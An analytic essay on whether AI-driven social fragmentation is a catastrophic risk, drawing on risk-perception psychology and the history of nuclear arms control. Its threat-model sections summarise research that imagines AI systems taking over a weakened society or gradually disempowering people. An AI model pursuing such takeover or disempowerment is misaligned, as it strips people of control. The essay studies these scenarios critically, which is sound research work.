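# Do societies recognise the dangers of AI-driven fragmentation? Lessons from risks recognised late

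## What is claimed about AI-driven fragmentation, and what it means to recognise a danger

AI-driven fragmentation occurs when artificial intelligence helps divide a society into groups that no longer share basic facts, trusted sources or the ability to act together. Researchers usually have ordinary systems in mind, namely the recommender algorithms that choose what appears in a social media feed and the generative models that produce text, images, voices and video on request. Several researchers have argued that such systems could cause a catastrophe by wearing down a society's ability to deal with its problems, even if no machine ever seizes power. Others think this argument is exaggerated. If the argument is right, a great deal depends on a shared and accurate awareness that a danger could be catastrophic, which is called existential clarity here.

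### Terms

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy. A town is highly polarised in this sense if half of it wants to double the fuel tax and the other half wants to abolish it. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing political camp. A father may agree with his daughter's fiancé about taxes, schools and the army, and still mind the marriage because the fiancé votes for the other party.

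Fragmentation goes further than either. Suppose the river authority warns the same town of a flood. Half the residents believe the gauge and start packing. The rest think the authority invents its readings, and there is no newspaper, official or engineer whom both halves would believe. The residents cannot decide together whether to leave, or afterwards whether to build a flood wall. People can quarrel bitterly over the fuel tax and still trust the same gauge, so evidence of polarisation is not automatically evidence of fragmentation, though writers on the subject often treat it as if it were.

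A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as mass death or the lasting collapse of institutions. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt over the next two centuries. Most authors cited below claim that the risk is existential, which is much harder to establish than a catastrophic risk.

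### From division to catastrophe

The most modest version of the argument is that fragmentation does not destroy anything by itself but makes other dangers harder to handle. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes this argument using the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely, or harder to prevent, without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive but which could push the states involved towards nuclear or biological weapons.

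Their argument starts with advertising. Platforms earn money from attention, so they tune their recommender systems to maximise engagement and time spent. Emotional and often angry material does well by that measure, so the systems promote it, and opposing camps become more entrenched. Misinformation then spreads more easily among people who already distrust the other side, and states that benefit from confusion add to it. In 2016, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency gathered large groups of like-minded Facebook users and gradually primed them for disinformation. A polarised public may then get representatives who will not compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws against pressing dangers. In a pandemic the damage is more direct, because quarantine, masks and vaccination depend on people trusting whoever asks for them. On climate change, the public and politicians have to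 agree that there is a danger before they can agree on a remedy.

The argument depends on the premise that disagreement is the bottleneck, and that a less divided society would have acted. That is plausible for vaccination but less obvious for nuclear arms, where a handful of people decide. A more serious problem is that nobody has supplied a number for how much fragmentation adds to the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that pandemics carry a 1% chance of ending civilisation this century. If fragmentation raises that chance by a tenth, it adds 0.1 percentage points; if it doubles the chance, it adds a full point. The argument is equally valid in both cases. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call comparisons of magnitude drawn from their own diagram "speculative at best", and they deliberately leave out AI's benefits. Their tentative ranking gives particular importance to tension between states,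 which affects five of the six sources of risk they consider.

A bolder claim is that fragmentation is part of the catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe of the usual AI literature, in which a superintelligent system abruptly wrecks the world, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. In her account, a disturbance spreads through the networks that connect economies, governments and armies, grows as further failures build on it, and past some threshold tips the whole system into a different state.

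Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Civilisation is weakened but still functioning when a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Distrust from years of disinformation hampers every attempt to restore order. Governments busy with crises at home fail to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

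Kasirzadeh's account leads to collapse only if damage outpaces repair. She allows for local recoveries, but the overall trend she describes is towards fragility. She raises the most important objection herself, which is that earlier civilisations collapsed without causing extinction or unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region reaches all the others, as COVID-19 did. This shows that shocks now travel further and faster, but not that recovery fails. The pandemic is also an awkward example, because although it disrupted economies everywhere, the same connections carried the vaccines. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later work and lists the search for early warning signals among the open problems, so on her account a society could be close to a threshold or far from it and have no way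 to tell.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains more concretely why the harms together should be worse than their sum. A polycrisis is a set of crises that aggravate one another. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact so that the total is much worse than if each had come alone, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. He defends the second claim, on which the argument mostly depends, by arguing that some harms reduce a society's capacity to respond to the others. Unemployment and inequality breed unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience. The rich can buy protection from the consequences and so have less reason to act. Disinformation, in a world that is changing too fast to follow, leaves people in separate bubbles, no longer able to agree on what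 is wrong.

That last item is fragmentation, and it can reinforce itself. Disinformation makes a society function worse, which may lead to job losses. These may alienate people, who then become more susceptible to disinformation. Bales sees several ways the situation could then get worse. Power could concentrate in a few hands because nobody can organise to stop it, people could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they cannot take them back, or AI systems could succeed in a takeover that a healthy society would have defeated. He adds in a footnote that a weakened society would also be more exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which is the risk-factor argument again.

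The argument depends on the interactions being harmful on balance, and they need not be. Bales concedes that a dramatic AI accident might prompt careful regulation, which would then limit other harms. He sets such cases aside because he is modelling failure, as NASA studies how a space mission could go wrong without claiming that it will. This is a reasonable way to decide what to study, but it cannot yield a probability, and Bales does not offer one. He also notes that, by early 2025, disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election outcomes.

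Fragmentation plays a smaller part in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people to take part in them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need citizens who cooperate. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that need fades, and people lose the influence they had through voting, consumer choice and being indispensable. This can happen without anyone intending it because, as Bales points out, a group that refuses to delegate to AI will tend to lose out to groups that do. The taxonomy in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups this account with the accumulative one as "gradual loss of control", and traces a path from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. Public disagreement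 about facts is not part of that path. Fragmentation matters when people try to resist, because those who cannot agree on what is going wrong will find it hard to take control back.

The crucial premise is that institutions keep serving human interests because humans participate in them. One objection is that laws, habits and moral conviction also help. A more pressing objection is that people who were losing their livelihoods and their votes would notice and fight.

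### Would people stand by?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, built a critique on that objection. The paper, from the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly criticises the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička objects that the feedback loops in these accounts only make matters worse and that the public in them is passive. Real publics interpret events and act on their interpretation, even when it is mistaken: if enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Workers have also resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers in the United States went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are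 skilled professionals and may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions differ so much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a global disempowerment.

Jedlička's charge is a little too strong against Kasirzadeh. In her account, citizens do resist when governments expand surveillance, but the governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička himself says that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. So the disagreement is over whether resistance would work, and the history helps less with that question than it seems to, since Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also accepts that events could follow the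 gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest broke out.

He thinks a plausible alternative is that AI will produce two hostile blocs, "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on the technology and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy to it, and that polarisation between them could become self-reinforcing past a certain threshold. Such a society might well be fragmented, with AI both a cause of the division and the issue people are divided over. The critique therefore weakens the claim that people will slide smoothly into powerlessness, but leaves the worry about division about as strong as before, perhaps slightly stronger. It barely affects the risk-factor argument, which doesn't depend on the public being passive.

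A simpler objection is that polarisation is harmful but nowhere near catastrophic. On this view, it leads to bad laws, spiteful elections and family quarrels, all of which countries can live with for a long time. Kasirzadeh answers a related objection from history, that past societies fell apart completely and people eventually rebuilt. This is a strong objection to the claim of existential risk, because one would need a special reason to think that the next collapse would be final. It is weaker against the claim of catastrophic risk, because a collapse that takes several generations to recover from still ruins the lives of those generations. Kasirzadeh allows her hypothesis to be read as a claim about catastrophic risk only, and that version is more likely to hold up. It still needs measured evidence that AI pushes societies from polarisation into fragmentation.

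### Five steps of recognition

The dispute over gradual scenarios comes down in large part to whether people would see what was happening and act while they still could. "Seeing" a danger covers several different achievements, and it helps to separate them:

1. Somebody detects the danger.
2. Experts believe in it.
3. It becomes salient to decision makers, meaning that it holds the attention of the people who decide.
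4. Those people give it priority over other aims.
5. They act on it in a binding way, through a law, a treaty or a budget rather than a statement of concern.

The recognition lag is the number of years between the first credible warning and the first binding action. Choosing both dates takes some judgement. In particular, a warning must have been credible by the standards of its own time, because otherwise lucky guesses would count. The steps in recognising a danger can also happen out of order, since a government may act while experts still disagree.

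People can believe in a danger for years before they act on it. In an invented example, an engineer finds a crack in the dam above a small town, and three colleagues check her work and agree. Within a year, a poll finds that 80% of residents think the dam could fail, and every councillor says so publicly. The councillors understand the danger and mean what they say, but each spring they put something else first in the budget, such as a leaking school roof, a bridge with a legal deadline or an imminent bus drivers' strike. The dam looks the same as it did the year before. A survey of opinion would report near-universal recognition, but the council doesn't vote the money for repairs until eleven years after the engineer's report. The recognition lag is therefore eleven years, and for at least ten of them most residents and every councillor already believed her.

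A society that is losing its shared facts is losing what it needs to agree that this is happening, whereas the crack in the dam does not affect the council's ability to discuss it. Bales similarly writes that a society in polycrisis would be less likely to recognise dangers, agree on the need to act, find a strategy and coordinate in carrying it out. He mentions that the turmoil might also make people more alert to the risks of AI, but doubts that this would make up for the loss.

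Recognition can be late only if the danger is real. Suppose a second survey of the dam finds that the crack is old and stable, and that the wall would have stood for another century without repairs. The warning was then a false alarm, meaning that the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted, and the councillors who mended the school roof first made the better choice, if only by luck. No comparable evidence has settled whether AI-driven fragmentation is a real danger. Polls can show how many experts or leaders worry about it, but not whether the worry is justified. Governments that give it little attention today may be neglecting a serious danger or may have their priorities about right.

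## Why slow and abstract dangers are noticed late

The councillors believed the engineer almost from the start but left the cracked dam alone for eleven years. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have offered many explanations for such delays. Some concern what individuals feel, and others how groups talk or how governments choose what to work on. Experiments and surveys support several of the claims about individuals. Most well-known accounts of groups and institutions are frameworks that give researchers a vocabulary for sorting cases but make few testable predictions.

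### What makes a danger frightening

People do not fear dangers in proportion to the deaths they cause. In a study published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine characteristics. These included whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or years later, and how well science understands the danger. The characteristics formed two clusters, and ratings within each cluster tended to rise and fall together. The first, which the researchers called dread, covers harms that seem catastrophic, probably fatal and frightening at gut level. The second, unknown risk, covers harms that are new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) placed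 81 hazards on a map with dread and unknown risk as its axes. Nuclear reactor accidents and nerve gas are at the dreaded end, and radiation and DNA technology are among the hazards at the unknown end.

Later surveys have found the same pattern. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with the same 30 items and almost the same wording. They recruited 83 Americans online in 2013 and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. The ranking of the risks had barely changed in nearly 40 years, and the two clusters appeared again, though dread counted for more than in the original. On a scale where each person gave the least risky item a 10, nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. Psychologists have since run a similar survey with newer items, including global warming and fake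 news on the internet, and the averaged ratings again formed the two clusters. All these surveys record how people describe dangers, which is different from what people or their governments do about them.

Many slow dangers inspire little dread. A checklist in Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of fine particles in the air. People fear them less than scientists' estimates of the harm would justify, because the pollution is chronic and awareness of it is low. But delay alone does not make a danger seem harmless. Slovic's map groups delay with novelty as factors that make a risk seem unknown, and people may well worry about a new chemical whose effects take decades to appear. People are more likely to overlook slow dangers that also seem familiar.

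In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber points out that people who picture climate change as a gradual shift in averages will think the risk is well understood and, in principle, avoidable by moving from Miami to Vancouver. Only the prospect of a rapid, worldwide upheaval is likely to provoke dread. The name of a danger also matters, and Weber cites evidence that reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use the disease's scientific name.

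### Experience and statistics

People can learn about a danger from their own experience or from what others tell them, often in numbers. Weber argues that experience influences them more, and illustrates this with two experiments she ran with Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais. Participants chose one of two decks of cards, then drew a card from it for real money. Every card in the first deck paid $9. In the second deck, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing. One group turned over as many cards as they liked before choosing, and only 24% picked the first, safe deck. Another group saw a pie chart of each deck's contents, and 72% picked the safe deck. The small chance of getting nothing bothered people much more when they saw it in a chart than when they discovered it by drawing cards.

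Weber's explanation is that people who learn by drawing form a running impression of each deck that gives recent cards the most weight. A blank that turns up once in ten draws usually hasn't appeared recently, so it has little influence, though it has too much just after it appears. By the same reasoning, a family that has lived beside a river for thirty years without a flood will underrate the risk of flooding until a flood happens, then overrate it for a while.

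Other experiments from 2004, by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, also found that people choose differently depending on how they acquire the same information. Weber's explanation for this difference is less certain. In another of the choices, participants could take a certain $1 or an even chance of $0 or $2. Of those who learned by drawing cards, 58% took the certain dollar, compared with 24% of those who saw the chart. Neither outcome of that gamble is rare, so something besides the neglect of rare events must have contributed. Applying the card results to climate is also an imperfect analogy, because a slow danger gets worse over time, while a deck stays the same however long people draw from it.

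Distance in time also makes dangers harder to grasp. Weber draws on a theory by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman that people think of near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. People can easily picture boarded windows and a packed car when a hurricane is due tomorrow, but very little comes to mind when they think of coastal flooding in fifty years. The sacrifices that would prevent the flooding are concrete and due now, so even a taxpayer who accepts the forecasts may feel the cost of a sea wall much more keenly than its benefit.

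### How the sense of normal moves

People judge whether things are getting worse by comparing them with what they consider normal, and their sense of normal can change as conditions do. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in his own field in 1995 and called it the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state and measured decline from there. Each generation started with fewer fish than the one before and thought the loss since then was modest. Pauly made this argument in a short essay and did not measure how fast the sense of normal changes.

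An illustration with invented numbers shows why the speed matters. Suppose that a condition worsens by d units a year, and that people's sense of normal moves a fraction a of the way towards current conditions each year. The change they feel is the gap between conditions and their sense of normal. Every year the gap grows by d, while adjustment removes a fraction a of the gap left from the year before. After n years the felt change is (d/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n), which levels off at d/a. With d = 1 and a = 0.25, it stops near 4:

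| Year | True change | Change people feel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.0 |

In year 20, conditions are twice as far from where they began as in year 10, but the change people feel is hardly any larger. If all 20 units had come in a single year, people would have felt all 20. People would still notice if the decline sped up, since the plateau rises to 8 if d doubles. But if the decline stopped in year 20, the felt change would fall below 1 within five years, and people would think things were nearly back to normal although nothing had improved.

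Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how quickly people's sense of normal weather changes. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, counted those that contained weather words, and compared the counts for each county and week with local temperatures. They treated a week as unusual if its temperature departed from the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

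By 2014 some counties had warmed a lot since that reference period, others had warmed little or even cooled, and the changes differed between seasons. The researchers could therefore test whether people comment less on an unusual week if they have had many like it. Their statistical model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users, as well as lasting differences between counties, regional seasons and nationwide changes from year to year.

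People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than usual or a hot, humid week was hotter than usual. After more than five years of the same unusual cold, they no longer remarked on it. The researchers estimate that people judge a temperature against the weather of two to eight years earlier, and that the weather two to four years earlier counts most. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise, and the effect of heat was smaller and much more uncertain when the analysis included drier places. If people compare temperatures only with those earlier years, the change they feel during steady warming levels off, as in the illustration. When temperatures rise by d a year, the felt change settles at d times the average age of the comparison years, which is between 2d and 8d however long the warming lasts.

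Less talk about the weather could mean that people have adapted, for example by buying better coats, and no longer mind the cold. To check, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had come to see the temperatures as normal but still found them unpleasant. The team then applied their estimate of how expectations shift to 40 climate simulations of a future with very high emissions. Measured against a fixed baseline, the warming over this century was very large, but against a baseline that moved with people's expectations, 26% of years were cooler than expected.

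People post on Twitter what they think is worth saying, so they can stop posting about a change that they still know is happening. The study also covers only one platform in one country for less than three years, and only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues suggest that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to.

*Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* gives limited support to that suggestion. In 1,605 survey responses, people who had lived through more record-hot days were more likely to rate 2022 as worse for daytime heat than earlier years. The effect was small, at about 0.008 points per record day on a five-point scale. Record days had no significant effect on belief in climate change.

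### How groups spread alarm or let it fade

Most people never see a large danger directly and depend on others to tell them about it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts rate as minor sometimes cause intense public concern and serious social and economic harm. In its framework, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours pass on information about a hazard, and each may make it seem more or less serious. A small leak at a chemical plant that injures nobody may still close the plant if enough people see it as a sign of worse to come.

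The framework also allows for the reverse, in which a serious hazard gets little response. Slow dangers are obvious candidates, since on most days there is no news to pass on. But the framework gives no way to predict whether concern about a hazard will grow or fade as people talk about it, so it is compatible with almost any level of public concern. It also uses the experts' assessment as the standard for judging the public response. Where experts disagree, as they do about AI-driven fragmentation, nobody can say whether that response is too strong or too weak.

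The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "availability cascade" for a process in which alarm reinforces itself. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and everyone who talks about the danger makes examples easier to recall. Once alarm is common, doubters may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous or ignorant, which makes agreement look wider than it is. The process can spread false alarms as easily as sound warnings. Similar pressures can also silence people who are worried about a danger. For example, a parent who is the only one at the school gate to mention it may not bring it up again.

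Weber also discusses the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one danger crowds out concern about others. James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Weber tested this on farmers in Argentina, who imagined two growing seasons, the second with a forecast of bad weather. For each season, the farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices. In the second season, worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each season, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

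The idea of a finite pool of worry remains disputed, and this evidence for it is not strong. A farmer who has just read a bad forecast may rate politics as less worrying because it now seems minor by comparison, without feeling any calmer about it. Weber adds that Americans seemed to worry less about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but many other things changed in those months. A limit on attention is easier to defend than a limit on worry, because a newspaper has only one front page, however many things its readers worry about.

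Worry may also subside too early. Weber found that farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change one thing, such as their irrigation or how they sold their crops, and rarely made a second change. She calls this the single action bias and suggests that the first step relieves the worry even if it does little to reduce the danger. Similarly, farmers in the Argentine study who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. But farmers with stored grain may need less insurance, so the correlation does not prove that relief was the reason. If the bias is real and also affects governments, a modest law could reduce the pressure for a better one.

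### What gets onto the agenda

A parliament sits for a limited number of days, so governments have to ration their attention, however many problems worry their members. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem tends to run in a cycle. For some time, experts know about the problem but few others care. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that something can be done. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines and shifts to another problem, although agencies and laws created during the period of alarm may remain.

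The political scientist John Kingdon described the same brief opportunity from the government's side. He argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together, opening a "window" that soon closes. Moore and colleagues apply this idea to their own results. If people stop remarking on unusual temperatures within a few years, public attention to the climate will be short-lived, and such windows may be few.

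Focusing events, which Thomas Birkland studied, often open these windows. The public and officials learn of an earthquake or an oil spill at almost the same moment, and campaigners who were already asking for a law have a vivid reason to ask again. In the baseline illustration, a jump of 20 units in one year feels five times as large as the same change spread over twenty years, which may partly explain why such events are so powerful. The laws passed afterwards are not necessarily good, and the event may not have been typical of the problem.

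Other researchers have focused on problems that officials know about but neglect. Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call a crisis a predictable surprise if some people knew of the underlying problem, it was getting worse and was likely to cause a crisis eventually, and leaders still did not give it priority or act fast enough. Fixing such problems usually costs money soon and brings benefits later, and it may threaten people who gain from the current arrangements. Arjen Boin and colleagues use the term creeping crisis for a threat that builds over a long period, produces warning incidents, and gets only intermittent attention and an inadequate response.

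Both terms are useful descriptions, but they are much easier to apply afterwards. A list of disasters that somebody predicted leaves out the problems that were also known and seemed to be getting worse, but came to nothing. A critic who accused the dam's councillors of ignoring a predictable surprise would have been wrong if the crack turned out to be stable.

There is firmer evidence on what voters reward. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has some reason to wait for the disaster, especially since voters see nothing when preparation succeeds. The result may not apply to slow dangers, because relief often reaches households as money, while preparation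 may be a stronger levee that nobody thinks about, so voters may be responding to the payment more than to its timing. But if preparation earns few votes even against a danger as familiar as flooding, it is unlikely to earn many against one that arrives gradually.

### Why polarisation would be easy to overlook

Political quarrels are old and familiar, and they rarely kill anyone immediately. People also believe, with some justification, that they choose their own news. Polarisation would therefore rank low on both dread and mystery on Slovic's map. AI may add some novelty, and a convincing fake video of a candidate could cause alarm. But people would probably worry about the video, and not about the gradual loss of newspapers and officials that both sides would believe if they called it a fake.

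Polarisation also lacks a single event that could focus attention on it. Even if fragmentation contributed to a disaster, something else would probably look like the cause. After the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario, for example, an inquiry would begin with the cyberattack and the power grid, and might never examine the years of distrust.

People do complain about polarisation, but it is hard to tell from their complaints whether it is getting worse. If division grew at a steady rate and people kept adjusting to it, the baseline illustration implies that complaints would level off while division kept growing. Complaints would also stay level if division were not growing and people simply liked to grumble about politics. Telling these possibilities apart would require a measure of division that does not depend on what people find remarkable.

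Moore and colleagues measured temperature with thermometers and used the mood of people's posts as a separate measure of harm. Researchers have no comparable agreed measure of polarisation, and its different forms may not rise and fall together. If people in 2026 mind marriage across party lines more than their parents did but still get along at work, one researcher may conclude that they have adapted to the dislike, and another that they have stopped noticing the damage.

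Blame also makes the danger harder to recognise. In a polarised society, each camp tends to blame the other for the division, whereas most people can fear a flood without disliking those who vote differently. An availability cascade may then develop separately in each camp, as each story of the other side's lies makes the next easier to believe. Both camps would be alarmed, but that alarm would itself be affective polarisation, so warnings could add to the problem. Political identity also affects how people interpret evidence about a danger, as it has with climate change. A politician who warned of the division itself would have to tell her supporters that they were partly at fault, and they might prefer a rival who blamed only the other side.

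## Nuclear weapons: early warnings by scientists, action after a crisis

Unlike polarisation, a nuclear explosion is easy to picture, yet governments were slow to bring nuclear weapons under control. After American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to agree on a ban on most nuclear tests, and 27 to limit their arsenals. Few people in those years doubted that the bomb was terrible, but its destructive power also gave governments a reason to own one.

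### From the first letter to the first treaty

The earliest well-known warning about nuclear weapons led to the building of a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on them. Einstein asked for faster American research, and within a few years the United States was running the Manhattan Project to build the weapon first.

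In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard and six other scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory considered the bomb's longer-term dangers. Their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) is usually called the Franck report, after the committee's chair, the physicist James Franck. It argued that the bomb could not stay secret for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the physics, and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The report was a credible warning by the standards of its time, since the scientists knew the subject and gave their reasons. 1945 is a better starting date than 1939, when Einstein warned of a German bomb.

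The bombing of Hiroshima showed that the scientists were right about the weapon, but the problem of controlling it remained unsolved. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should run all dangerous nuclear work, inspect freely and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. The American plan would have required it to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the United States was still armed. The United States would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year. Both governments knew what the bomb could do, and their fear of it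 may have made it harder to give up.

The American public also partly recognised the danger. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that ordinary Americans' beliefs had changed very little since 1945. They thought nuclear war fairly unlikely and utterly destructive, and seldom worried about it. In the early 1950s, however, 68% expected the military to protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. The share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% by 1983. People also pictured nuclear war in rather abstract terms. Those interviewed by telephone spoke of total ruin more often than of burned bodies or dead relatives, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering.

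On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and scattered radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Test-ban talks began in 1958 and the nuclear powers stopped testing, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed.

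A ban was therefore already on the agenda in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war "between 1 in 3 and even", as quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018). Nobody can check that estimate, but Kennedy evidently believed that war had been close. *ABLE ARCHER at 35* describes the crisis as the catalyst for détente, the easing of relations between the two powers.

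Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had both thought of nuclear risk partly as a way to put pressure on the other, but during the crisis they found that they did not fully control it. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy comparing the crisis to a knot that both men were pulling tighter. The next day Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Letters between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on the radio. Each now had good evidence that the other also feared an accidental war, which gave them something to bargain over though they trusted each other little.

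In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections each would accept.

The Cuban crisis of 1962 is a textbook focusing event, but the treaty that followed it mainly dealt with the older problem of fallout. The treaty removed no warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles. Soviet leaders did so partly to avoid being outgunned in the next confrontation. The crisis therefore encouraged both restraint and a faster build-up.

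### The second alarm, in 1983

By the early 1980s relations had deteriorated again, and two campaigns in the autumn of 1983 tried to help people understand nuclear war. One began with a scientific study. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war would block out most sunlight. In their baseline case, with explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, surface temperatures would fall to −25°C and crops would die. Sagan announced this on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, almost two months before the journal *Science* printed the paper, and he hired a public relations firm to promote it. In the article, he advised readers to write to President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Later models in the 1980s produced milder cooling, though still enough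 to threaten harvests.

The other was a television film, *The Day After*, which the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November. In the film, Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City, and the people of nearby Lawrence, Kansas, die slowly afterwards. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Researchers had ample notice of the broadcast and prepared questionnaires, so the film's effects are unusually well documented.

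Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film *The Day After* was broadcast, on the same evening. The film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war, and the one surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan. Fiske lists more than a dozen reports that found the same result on policy, using local and national samples and intervals from minutes to months. People thought about nuclear war more and pictured its aftermath as even bleaker than before, but the extra attention faded after several weeks. People who had not watched were affected too, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film. Opinion on the best-known policy question also had little room to move, since 77% already favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms.

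Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, people felt less able to help prevent a war and had less desire to survive one, but more of them, especially viewers, intended to do something against it. The first finding conflicts with Fiske's review, which concluded that the film left people's sense of their own political influence essentially unchanged. The survey's design cannot settle the disagreement, because almost everyone was exposed to the controversy and there was no unaffected group for comparison.

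Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from their neighbours in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens could do something about it. A film that made people think about nuclear war more but weakened their belief that they could do something about it would have frightened them without moving many to act. Some viewers telephoned antinuclear groups, mostly for information, but the White House did not receive a large number of letters.

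The autumn's publicity did not make war seem more likely either. Powell averaged the answers to 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 and found that the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war peaked at 40% in 1982. It was 39% in 1983 and 22.5% in 1991. The questions differed in wording and time span, so the small drop from 1982 to 1983 means little, but there is no sign of a jump.

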